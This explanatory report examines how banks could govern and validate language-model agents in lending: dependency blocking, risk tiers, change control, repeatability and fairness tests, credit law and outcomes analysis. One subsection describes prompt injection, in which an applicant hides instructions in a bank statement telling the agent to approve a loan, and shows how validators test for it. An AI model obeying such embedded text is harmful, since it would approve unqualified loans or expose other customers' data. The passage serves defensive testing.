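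Suppose the invented lender splits its work among four agents. One extracts income, one retrieves the credit history, one makes the decision using both, and one drafts the letter to the applicant. If the income agent fails its test, the software blocks the decision and letter agents, while the credit history agent keeps running. Each blocked agent's severity score rises by 15 points for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one. The letter agent, with one of each upstream, would gain 20 points. The score helps staff set priorities but does not affect which agents the software blocks.

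The software builds the inventory by scanning each agent's configuration file on a regular schedule and whenever someone changes it. The scan records the language model's name, provider and version, the tools, a fingerprint of the instructions, and any upstream agents the developers declared. It does not record the policy text, so the inventory would miss a change in the debt limit unless the lender added that text or declared the retrieval system as an upstream dependency.

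The only evidence for the proposal is a simulation of 17 invented agents, with no language model running. Narayanan and Nagaraj forced one agent to fail, and the software blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. The blocking rule guarantees this result, so the simulation shows only that the code follows the rule, not that banks can list all their dependencies or that the tests would catch a faulty agent. An error would pass unblocked through any undeclared dependency.

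Blocking everything downstream could also create a lot of work for the lender's officers. If the income agent failed its test, they would have to take over every application until it passed again. Drawing the graph would still be useful at a bank that let staff decide whether to block, because it would show them which decisions to check.

### Risk tiers

Banks cannot give every model the same attention, so they sort them into tiers. SR 26-2 bases the tiers on materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how significant a model's output is to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by portfolio size. Purpose is assessed qualitatively. The Federal Reserve says models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk than others. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and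 watch for conditions that would make it material.

The OCC's main factors are consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight. Morrison Foerster adds others from the framework, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how the decision affects customers and how broad the agent's permissions are.

SR 26-2 excludes agents, so a bank could apply its test to them only by analogy. Suppose the invented lender uses an agent throughout a large personal loan portfolio. The ratings below are illustrative, not official.

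| Role | Materiality, by analogy with SR 26-2 | Risk on the OCC's factors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Medium. It informs every decision, but officers have the full file. | Low to medium. A poor summary can mislead, but an officer decides. |
| Extractor, with no routine check of its figures | High. Every ratio and score depends on its figures. | Medium to high. It cannot refuse anyone, but nobody reviews its errors before they affect a decision. |
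| Decider, with an officer approving each decision | High. It shapes credit risk across the portfolio. | Medium to high, depending on how closely officers check. |
| Decider, with no review | High, for the same reason. | High. The consequences are serious and the bank has transferred the whole decision. |

The two approaches differ most for small pilots. Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets lets an agent decide $2 million of emergency loans without review. The bank might deem the agent immaterial because the exposure is tiny, although the agent's purpose, managing credit risk, counts against this. The pilot ranks high on the OCC's factors because each wrong refusal could seriously harm someone and no officer would see it. The OCC's factors are the better guide here, since portfolio size doesn't measure the harm to each applicant.

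Narayanan and Nagaraj offer a formula for tiering agents:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10, and autonomy from 1 to 5 on the scale described earlier. Each tool adds from 0.5 points for reading internal data to 5 points for an irreversible action such as a credit decision, up to a total of 20. Agents that score at least 28.5 belong in the top tier, and those below 15.2 in the lowest.

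An agent that makes credit decisions without human review has an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 5. If it can fetch a bureau report (1 point), search internal policy (0.5) and issue a credit decision (5), it scores 32.6 and falls in the top tier. An agent that extracts figures into a temporary database, with staff reviewing only exceptions, would score about 18 and fall in the middle tier if its impact were 7, the value Narayanan and Nagaraj give a document classification agent.

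The formula gives human approval a lot of weight. If an officer has to approve every action, the decider's autonomy falls to 1 and its score to 8.6, in the lowest tier. No agent at that level of autonomy can score more than 14, whatever its impact or tools. The lower score makes sense only if officers examine each case properly. Otherwise, a bank could move its riskiest agent to the lowest tier by adding an approval button that busy staff press without reading the file. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the weights and tier boundaries themselves instead of deriving them from losses or errors at banks, so the scores are best used to compare agents and prompt discussion.

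### Models the bank cannot inspect

A bank that rents its language model can see its inputs, the model's outputs, the version name and any documents the provider publishes. It usually cannot see the training data or the model's parameters. A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has the parameters and controls the version, but usually does not have the training data.

Banks already face a milder form of this problem with vendor scorecards. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary, but holds that the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice includes learning about the product's design, development data and performance, and having internal or outside experts validate it. The bank should also monitor the product's results and evaluate any customisations it makes.

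Some of this applies well to a rented language model. The instructions, policy text and tools are the bank's own customisation, so its validators can examine them fully. They can also test the workflow on the bank's own loan files. Development data is harder to assess. A scorecard vendor can describe the borrowers whose data it used to build its model, and a validator can check whether they resemble the bank's applicants. A language model's training text contains no comparable sample of borrowers, so even full disclosure would not allow that comparison, and validators have to rely mainly on testing with the bank's own files.

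US supervisors may soon become more flexible about what vendors disclose. In September 2026, the three banking agencies and the credit union regulator proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendors. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank could decide that other factors compensate for information a financial technology partner is not permitted to share. For a language model provider, strong test results might be one such factor, although the proposal does not appear to address that case. The bank would remain liable for what its vendors do when performing regulated banking activities.

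The proposal would also drop the 2023 guidance's lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts. A bank would have to decide for itself which terms to seek from a language model provider. For a lending agent, the most useful terms are probably the right to stay on a named version, advance notice of updates and retirements, and a period when both the old and new versions are available.

### When a part changes

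Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its provider changes the underlying language model, and reinstate it only after revalidation. They allow no exceptions in the top two tiers. Their software would check for a new version every hour for top-tier agents, every day for the middle tier and every week for the lowest. Even with hourly checks, a lender that decides 60 applications an hour could issue 60 decisions from an unvalidated version before the software detected the change. The check would also miss a change that the provider made without altering the version name. Staying on a named version is safer, and the bank can also regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases.

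Retiring a model version is harder to manage because the provider sets the deadline. Every workflow that uses the old version, which the inventory should list, needs a replacement at about the same time. SR 26-2 lets a bank use a model before validation is complete in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need, if it considers suitable controls like limits on use or closer monitoring. By analogy, the hypothetical lender could let the new version recommend decisions while officers made them. Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule would keep a top-tier agent switched off until it passed validation, which is safer for applicants but practical only if the lender has enough officers or a working scorecard.

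The bank also needs to control its own edits. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat any change to the instructions as a model change. Their software compares a fingerprint of the current instructions with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ. This catches unauthorised edits, but it treats a corrected spelling mistake like a new rule for refusing applicants. The Federal Reserve is less strict and lets the timing and nature of validation vary with the frequency and scope of changes. For the invented workflow, a reasonable policy between the two might look like this.

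| Change | Retesting before the workflow returns to normal use |
|---|---|
| New language model version | Full validation of every workflow that uses it |
| Reworded instructions | All stored test cases; full validation if the edit changes what the agent may decide |
| New policy limit | Update the expected answers, then test cases on both sides of the old and new limits |
| Rebuilt retrieval index | Check that it returns the current passages, then rerun cases that depend on them |
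| Changed bureau report format | Test the tool alone, then rerun complete cases |
| New tool that can take action | Reassess the risk tier, then test the agent's use of the tool and its limits |
| Refitted scorecard | Validate the scorecard, then test how the agent uses the new scores |
| Less human review | Reassess the risk tier and validate to the standard of the new tier |
| New loan product or market | Validate on files from that product or market |

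A new policy limit needs particular care because it changes some of the correct answers. If the lender raised its debt limit from 40% to 45%, the invented applicant would pass the debt test and fail only on late payments. A test set with the old answers would mark an agent wrong for applying the new policy correctly. If the retrieval index still held both versions of the policy, the agent might sometimes retrieve the old one.

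Small changes can also add up. Five edits that each alter 1% of decisions could together alter nearly 5%, even if each looked harmless compared with the previous version. The bank should compare every new version with the last one that went through full validation. The validators, not the developers, should decide whether a change is minor, because developers have an interest in avoiding the delay of a full validation.

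## Testing design and behaviour before use

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. Validators of a scorecard begin with its design, because this explains almost everything the scorecard does. An agent's design explains much less of its behaviour, so most of the evidence has to come from running the agent on test files.

### Conceptual soundness without a theory

A validator can go through a scorecard one variable at a time. Recent late payments lower an applicant's score because people who have paid late are more likely to default, and the validator can confirm this from the bank's past loans. If the developer also included the hour of the application, the validator could ask why, and have the variable removed if the only justification was a correlation in one year's data.

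A language model agent has no list of variables for the bank to justify. The model has billions of parameters, and a validator can't tell from them whether an applicant's employer, spelling or surname will affect the decision.

SR 26-2 excludes agents, but its guidance on evaluating models is still useful for models of this kind. The Federal Reserve accepts that evaluating theoretical construction suits some models, while for others interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical.

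Interpretability measures estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find two common ones, SHAP and LIME, poorly suited to text because they take a lot of computation and give results word by word. Learning that the word "paid" mattered would not tell a validator whether the agent had recognised a late payment. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call instead for methods such as tracing each fact in the output to its source in the documents. This helps with individual files, but they consider it much harder to explain how a generative model behaves in general.

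Benchmarking is probably more useful in lending. The validator runs the same files through a simpler method to see whether the agent's extra complexity is justified. For the invented applicant, a few lines of code could reliably apply both of the bank's fixed rules. A language model is more useful for material that code handles badly, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment. The validator might therefore conclude that the agent should only extract information from the documents, and that code should apply the rules.

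Validators can also question the bank's own design choices, such as the settings for the language model's randomness and for how much text it can take in at once. Two years of bank statements from a self-employed applicant might exceed that text limit.

### A framework for generative models

Bhattacharyya and colleagues group their tests under two of SR 11-7's headings, six under conceptual soundness and five under outcomes analysis. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to the invented lender.

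| Item | Application to a lending agent |
|---|---|
| Literature review | Look for published weaknesses of the language model, such as errors on long documents |
| Data quality | Check that test files resemble real applicants, that staff labelled the answers consistently, and that private data cannot leak |
| Specification | Ask for the reasons behind the instructions and settings |
| Explainability | Find the source in the file for each fact the agent reports |
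| Fairness | Compare results across protected groups |
| Benchmarking | Compare with fixed rules, a scorecard or another language model |
| Performance and replication | Measure accuracy on labelled files, then repeat the runs |
| Robustness | Reword, misspell or reorder the input |
| Weak spots | Measure accuracy separately for groups of similar files |
| Hallucination | Look for facts that the file does not support |
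| Toxicity | Look for inappropriate language, mainly in letters and summaries |

Outcomes analysis here means comparing the agent's output with a correct or expected answer. Checking whether approved borrowers later repay is a separate test that takes much longer.

Testers search for weak spots, where errors are concentrated in one kind of applicant. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test files come from self-employed applicants, and that the agent handles 80% of those correctly and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 98%, yet it mishandles one in five files from self-employed applicants. If the files have no labels identifying such groups, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software to cluster them by the meaning of their text.

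Three automated checks can help detect hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false. One uses a separate language model to test whether the source documents contradict the output. Another generates the output several times and looks for inconsistencies, but this would miss an agent that misreads a pay slip the same way every time. The last turns the key facts in the output into questions, has a language model answer them independently, and compares the answers with the original. All three can be wrong, so people still need to review a sample and estimate the error rate.

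The framework by Bhattacharyya and colleagues fits the assistant role best. They had summaries, document searches and first drafts in mind, and one of their controls requires qualified people to review the output before anyone uses it for a decision. An agent that extracts data or makes decisions without review would violate that control. The framework also includes no test of whether an agent calls its tools correctly, so a bank would have to add one.

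### Running the same file repeatedly

A repeatability test is an easy place to start because the validator doesn't need to know the correct answers. The validator freezes the version of every part of the workflow and chooses some test files, including borderline ones. The validator then runs each file through the workflow many times, using a fresh session for each run so that earlier runs cannot influence later ones, and records the decision and the figures behind it every time.

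Suppose 20 runs of one borderline file give 17 approvals and 3 refusals. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to pair the runs, and 17 × 3 = 51 of those pairs, or 27%, contain one approval and one refusal. Two applicants with identical files would therefore have roughly a one in four chance of getting different decisions from the agent.

A scorecard gives the same file the same result every time, so its disagreement rate would be zero. In many banks, loan officers are a fairer comparison for an agent because they also disagree about borderline files. A bank could measure how often they disagree by giving the same files to several of them, but it would still have to decide how much disagreement it can justify to an applicant.

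Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's refusal rate. Three refusals in 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 36%, using a standard 95% interval. Fifteen in 100 would narrow the range to between 9% and 23%. Rare errors are harder to find, since an agent that wrongly refuses a file 1% of the time would still complete 20 runs without an error 82% of the time.

Banks cannot assume that a language model will respond to identical requests in the same way, even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word. But Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, sent three identical requests at temperature zero to a model on their own hardware and got two different actions. They attribute such differences to the way processors batch requests and round numbers.

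A highly repeatable agent can still be wrong. For example, it could misread the 40% limit as 45% in all 20 runs.

### Changing the wording or the order

Sensitivity tests change something that should not affect the agent's decision. The validator might replace "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income" with "approve only if debt payments are 40% of income or less", keeping the other instructions the same. Other tests could add spelling mistakes or move the bureau report ahead of the pay slips. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also recommend reordering the passages that a search tool retrieves.

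Comparing one run before the change with one run after it would reveal little, because in the example above two runs disagree 27% of the time even when nothing changes. The validator needs many runs of each version and a way to compare the two sets.

Garcia-Lorite of the Spanish bank BBVA and Merino of the insurer VidaCaixa propose a testing method in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026). They treat each response as one draw from a probability distribution. The validator fixes the model, instructions and settings, runs the task many times, sorts the responses by outcome, and records the share of each. The validator then makes one change, repeats the runs and measures how far the shares have moved.

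Their simplest measure of that movement is the total variation distance. If p is the share of each outcome before the change and q the share after it, then

distance = ½ × the sum of |p − q| over all outcomes

Suppose the original instructions produce 17 approvals and 3 refusals, and the reworded instructions produce 12 and 8. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ × (|0.85 − 0.60| + |0.15 − 0.40|) = 0.25. This measure ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same range but weights the changes differently, and is about 0.06 here.

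If the agent can only approve or refuse, the total variation distance is the size of the change in the refusal rate, so the framework adds little to counting refusals. It is more useful if the agent can also refer a file to an officer or ask for another document, because a change could then turn many approvals into referrals without affecting the refusal rate.

Chance can also produce a distance above zero. Even if the wording had no effect, about 16% of tests with 20 runs of each version would show a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 8 refusals. Garcia-Lorite and Merino recommend estimating this uncertainty by resampling the results.

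One of their two experiments closely resembles the invented case. A borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 towards debts and has missed no payments. The instructions classify a debt-to-income ratio between 30% and 50% as medium risk. This borrower's ratio is 40%, so the correct answer is medium risk. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, to classify the borrower, using five wordings of the question and 100 runs at each of three temperatures.

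The model sometimes classified the borrower as high risk, and how often depended strongly on the wording. Telling it to review the ratio did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes on a task this simple, but a bank choosing a cheap model for high volumes should expect to find some.

One prompt wording asked the model for a classification followed by an explanation. In some runs the model wrote "High risk", worked out the ratio, and then corrected itself to medium. Garcia-Lorite and Merino found that every response to this wording was correct if they counted the final classification, but some were wrong if they counted the first. A loan system that reads only the first line would act on the wrong classification in those runs. The validator therefore has to score the same part of the response that the bank's software uses.

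The same method can measure whether a control works. Suppose 15 of 100 runs wrongly refuse a file, and adding a calculator reduces this to 5. The control has cut the error rate by 10 percentage points, or 67% of its original level. A control can also cause new errors, so Garcia-Lorite and Merino let the bank assign a cost to each outcome and compare the expected loss with and without the control.

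Testing 200 files in five wordings each, with 100 runs per wording, would take 100,000 runs. Even that would not cover every wording, because nobody can list them all in advance.

### Checking tools and policy

To test tool use, the validator replaces the live tools with stand-ins that return prepared answers. The validator then knows what the agent should do at each step, and can check the agent's tool calls as well as its final decision.

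In one test case, two customers share a name, and the agent has to request the right person's report. In another, the credit bureau's service returns an error. The agent should try again or stop, but it might treat the missing report as a clean history. For calculations, the validator checks which numbers the agent sent. The record of the agent's requests matters even when its decision is right. For example, an agent could correctly refuse an invented applicant for excessive debt but miss the applicant's late payments because it never requested the bureau report.

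Policy tests use files for which the written policy gives a definite answer. The most informative files fall just above or just below a limit. A small set for the invented lender might look like this.

| Debt payments as share of income | Late payments in past year | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 39.9% | 0 | Passes both rules |
| 40.0% | 0 | Passes both rules, because the policy refuses only above 40% |
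| 40.1% | 0 | Refuse for debt |
| 30% | 1 | Passes both rules |
| 30% | 2 | Refuse for late payments |
| 43% | 2 | Refuse for both |
| Unknown, because the pay slip is unreadable | 0 | Ask for the document or refer to an officer |

The last row tests whether the agent can identify cases it cannot yet decide, which a scorecard never has to do. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, ran a similar comparison for small-business insurance, where a guidebook serves as the equivalent of a lending policy. They tested a language model alone, one with retrieved guidebook passages, and a system of several agents that also checked outside data and evaluated rules step by step. The multi-agent system did best overall, and its advantage was largest when a case required several rules or lacked information. The cases were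 synthetic and concerned insurance, so the ranking may not hold for loans, but lenders could copy the types of case.

### Hostile text in applicants' documents

A lending agent reads documents that the applicant supplies, and a language model does not reliably distinguish between text it should analyse and instructions it should follow. An applicant could add text to a bank statement instructing the agent to approve the loan. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A scorecard is not vulnerable to it because it receives only numbers in fixed fields, though an applicant can still submit false information.

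The validator can start with files that the policy clearly refuses and add instructions aimed at the agent to one of the applicant's documents. Some versions should hide these instructions from human readers, for instance in very faint type. The validator runs each file many times with and without the added text and compares the refusal rates. The validator also needs to check the record of tool calls, because an attack could leave the decision unchanged and still make the agent retrieve another customer's data. Files with innocent requests, such as an employer's letter asking for a prompt reply, show whether a defence also harms honest applicants.

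If 300 attempts all fail, the validator can be fairly confident that attacks of the same kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. The result does not cover untested kinds of attack, and real attackers can keep changing their text until something works. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call for extensive testing against attempts to bypass a model's restrictions and for filters on its inputs. Limiting the agent's tools is probably more dependable, since an agent with no tool for issuing approvals cannot be tricked into issuing one.

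### Matched applicants

Discrimination tests also change a detail that should not affect the decision, such as a sign of the applicant's race or sex. Researchers have long sent employers matched job applications that differ only in the name. Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to run the same kind of test on language models in hiring, lending and medical triage.

For lending, the researchers wrote 12 synthetic applicant profiles and paired each with six names chosen to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Each model approved or refused the loan and assigned an interest-rate tier from 1 (the cheapest) to 5. The researchers repeated each request two or three times.

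They also varied the instructions. In one version the model decided directly, and in others it first reasoned step by step or simulated a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. Another let it request more information. A control version was as long as the reasoning instruction but did not call for reasoning. For each profile, they measured the gap in tiers between the best-treated and worst-treated names.

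| Instruction | Average gap, Claude Haiku | Average gap, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Longer instruction without reasoning | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Reason step by step | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Simulated debate | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| May request information | 0.83 | 1.08 |

The gap of 0.78 tiers is smaller than the gap of about one tier that Morla and colleagues would have expected among six names from chance alone, given how much Claude Haiku's results varied when the name stayed the same. An earlier draft of their paper mistakenly compared the gap among six groups with the difference between two identical runs, and reported the ratio of 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. If results are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of six random results are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random results, which accounts for almost all of the reported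 ratio.

None of the ten lending tests found a statistically significant difference between the groups. Asking for reasoning did not produce one either. Llama's gap of 1.08 was larger than its usual variation, but no group consistently did better or worse across the profiles. The lowest group approval rate was always at least 85% of the highest, above the 80% threshold that US employment regulators use as a warning sign.

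The experiment does not show whether using tools changes disparities. When a model asked for more information, the software returned nothing and the model decided anyway. Each test was a single request, so the tests could not detect bias that enters through a credit bureau report or builds up over several steps.

The test could have missed moderate differences. With three repeats of 12 profiles, Morla and colleagues estimate a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the model's own variation, but only a 48% chance for a shift of 0.5. Claude Haiku approved 94% of the borderline profiles and 36% of those meant as clear refusals, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56% of the borderline profiles, so its results are more informative about whether names affect decisions.

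In hiring, by contrast, four tests found small but statistically significant differences, and the white male names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that finding no bias in one task means there is none in another, or that any bias will favour the group it expects. The names also suggest social class, and the Hispanic names suggest foreign birth, so the test cannot isolate the effect of race.

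Testing is fairly inexpensive. A full set of 1,080 requests to Claude Haiku cost about $2.20. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three repeats for a more sensitive test. Running the whole workflow with its tools connected would cost a bank more, but it would test the system that applicants actually face.

### Neutral criteria with unequal effects

Tests that change only the applicant's name show whether the name influences the agent. They miss disparate impact, the US legal term for a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group more than another.

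In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office about its lending, including its use of AI models. According to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), one model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms.

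A matched-name test would probably have missed this disparity, which came from the colleges applicants attended. Two applicants from the same college would have received the same score whatever their names. Earnest would have had to compare results across groups of applicants to find the disparity. The attorney general alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and trained them on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. Earnest agreed to stop using the college variable and a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. It also agreed to adopt written AI policies and report regularly to the attorney general's office.

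The office described Earnest's systems as algorithmic models and did not mention language model agents. An agent could make this kind of problem harder to find. Earnest's college variable was an identifiable input that the company could remove, but a language model has learned a lot about colleges, employers and neighbourhoods from its training text and could use that information even if nobody chose it as a criterion. The validator can test for this by changing only the college in otherwise identical files, and by comparing approval rates across groups in a large, realistic sample. To compare rates by race, US lenders often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, because they generally may not ask applicants their race outside mortgages.

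### Disparate impact in US credit law

A lender's exposure to disparate-impact claims now depends on the type of loan and the state. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in all kinds of credit. For almost 50 years, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised an "effects test" for neutral practices with unequal results. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test and declared that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the change took effect on July 21 and that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

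A court may strike down the rule. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. In January, the housing department proposed rescinding its regulations on such claims, which would leave courts to decide when they are valid, according to *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026). The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some small-business credit, according to *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor,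 2026). A lender might want an agent to make quick decisions on these same products.

State law can still apply to them, as the Earnest case shows. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, among other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block it. The association says in its complaint that officials believe the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It argues that the rule would push lenders to consider race, which federal law forbids.

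For the hypothetical $20,000 personal loan, comparing approval rates across groups may therefore have no use under current federal rules but could be essential in a state that recognises disparate impact. The matched-name test is relevant in every state, since ECOA still prohibits treating applicants differently because of race. If an agent did this without anyone at the bank intending it, a court might have to decide whether it was intentional discrimination. The CFPB might not pursue such a case, because it now looks for direct evidence of intent.

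## Checking decisions against loan outcomes and monitoring for drift

An agent can pass every test of policy and wording and still approve people who do not repay. Banks check for this with outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what borrowers later did. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve recommends quantitative outcomes analysis when a model relies heavily on expert judgment, to find out how good that judgment is. The guidance excludes agents, but this recommendation suits them well because an agent's reading of a loan file is also a kind of judgment.

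### Default rate, ranking and calibration

The default rate is the share of loans that borrowers fail to repay as agreed. The bank has to define default in advance, for example as a payment at least 90 days late within two years. If an agent approves 2,000 loans and 100 default, the default rate is 5%. An agent could achieve a very low rate by refusing almost everyone, so comparing it fairly with a scorecard requires both to approve the same share of applicants.

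The usual measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Hanley and McNeil explained the measure this way for medical tests, using diseased and healthy patients, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. An agent that writes only "approve" or "refuse" gives the bank almost nothing to rank, so the bank would also have to ask it for a probability of default.

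Those probabilities also need to be calibrated, so that they match actual default rates. The AUC measures only ranking, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged but make the bank expect half as many defaults.

The credit model in CredWise had an AUC of 0.71, meaning that it ranked pairs of borrowers correctly 71% of the time. When Tiwari checked its calibration, the raw probabilities differed from actual default rates by 29 percentage points on average. A standard correction reduced this to 6 points without changing the ranking. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. The corrected probabilities scored 0.127, only slightly better than the 0.133 from giving every borrower the average default rate for 2018.

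### Language models compared with conventional credit models

CredWise predicts default with a conventional model built with XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Other researchers have asked language models to make the prediction themselves, and early results were poor. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 on Lending Club loans and got an AUC of 0.505 with a simple prompt, compared with 0.643 for XGBoost.

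Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, tested a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They gave it the records of 2,000 existing credit card clients and 12 labelled examples, and asked for each client's probability of default. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 24,000 other clients. Claude's AUC was 0.719, against 0.733 for the logistic regression and 0.790 for the random forest. The gap with the logistic regression could easily be due to chance, but the gap with the random forest is too large for that. They had switched off Claude's extended reasoning, which may have lowered its score.

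Claude identified 47% of the defaulters and the forest 37%. But Claude also flagged more clients, 20% against 12%, which weakens the evidence in its favor because a lender can make any model flag more people by lowering its cutoff. The F1 score combines the share of defaulters a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. When Datta and Prahallad gave defaulters more weight in the forest's training, its F1 score rose to 0.538 on a larger test set. The best prompt for Claude reached 0.529.

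Adding the forest's probability to the prompt raised Claude's AUC to 0.782, about level with the forest alone, but adding Claude's output to a forest made no significant difference. Both models had the same columns of data, and Claude apparently extracted nothing useful from them that the forest had not.

Three other studies used models with downloadable weights. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small language models with LightGBM, another form of gradient boosting, on Lending Club loans. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues, 2025) predicted financial distress at companies in four central European countries. *V4FinBench* (2026) used the same company records but also trained a language model on some of them. The last two studies define distress as a combination of bad accounting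 ratios, not a missed loan payment.

| Study | Borrowers | Language model's AUC | Conventional model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and Prahallad | Credit card clients | Claude Sonnet 5: 0.72 | Random forest: 0.79 |
| AlMarri and colleagues | Lending Club borrowers | Gemma 2 9B: 0.67; Llama 3.1 8B: 0.65; Qwen 2.5 7B: 0.61 | LightGBM: 0.73 |
| Kostrzewa and colleagues | Companies, four years ahead | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.78 | XGBoost: 0.89 |
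| *V4FinBench* | Companies, four years ahead | Llama 3 8B, after training on the task: 0.58 | XGBoost: 0.86 |

Most of these comparisons favor the conventional models, because they learned from thousands of past cases and the language models saw at most 20 examples. *V4FinBench* gave Llama and XGBoost the same training records, and Llama still did far worse. In the same study, TabPFN, a model trained on tables instead of text, matched or beat gradient boosting at longer horizons, so the weakness seems to come from treating a table of numbers as text. Apart from Claude Sonnet 5, the language models are small or dated, and newer ones would probably narrow the gap.

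In the study by Kostrzewa and colleagues, Llama 3.3's probabilities of distress also clustered around a few values, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, although fewer than 1% of the companies were in distress. Such estimates would be of little use to a lender that wants to approve applicants with less than a 5% risk of default.

Language models may still help predict default. All four studies in the table used structured records, but an agent may be most useful for reading what applicants write. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes research in which a language model scored borrowers' loan descriptions and the scores improved default prediction. A bank could test this on its own loans by adding such a score to its scorecard and checking whether the AUC rises.

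### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A borrower who never makes a payment is 90 days late about four months after taking out the loan, but others pay for two years and then lose their jobs. Yang's dataset contains 894,013 three-year loans made between January 2013 and May 2017, and the last of them reached the end of their terms in 2020.

Leaving out unfinished loans shortens the wait but distorts the result. Tiwari did this, and the 2018 test set has 56,311 loans, compared with 169,300 for 2017, probably because most 2018 loans were still running when the data ended. The remaining borrowers repaid or defaulted early, so their default rate of 15.75% may be quite different from the eventual rate for all 2018 loans. A better method is to observe every loan for the same period, such as 12 months, and count the defaults within it.

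A lender cannot observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. The CredWise model predicted that 22,091 borrowers in the test set would default at its chosen cutoff, but 16,342 of them repaid. Tiwari could count these errors only because Lending Club had lent to everyone in the dataset. A lender that had used the model to refuse these borrowers would have avoided 5,749 defaults but never learned that the other 16,342 would have repaid. The dataset also has no repayment outcomes for the applicants Lending Club refused.

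An agent's wrongful refusals are invisible in the same way. Suppose it starts refusing everyone with a gap in employment, although most of them would repay. The default rate among approved borrowers might stay at 5% or fall, and the bank would see only that it was making fewer loans.

Credit modellers call the attempt to fill this gap "reject inference". One method is to check later credit bureau reports to see whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid. This misses people whom every lender refused, and the other loan may have had different terms. A more reliable method is to approve a random sample of the applicants the agent would refuse. If the invented lender approved 200 such applicants, 20% defaulted and each default cost $10,000, it would lose $400,000 before counting interest from the others. The experiment would also leave 40 people with debts they could not repay.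 The lender could reduce both the loss and the number of people harmed by sampling only applicants whom the agent would refuse and the scorecard would approve, since their repayment records would show which of the two is right.

### What the language model already knows

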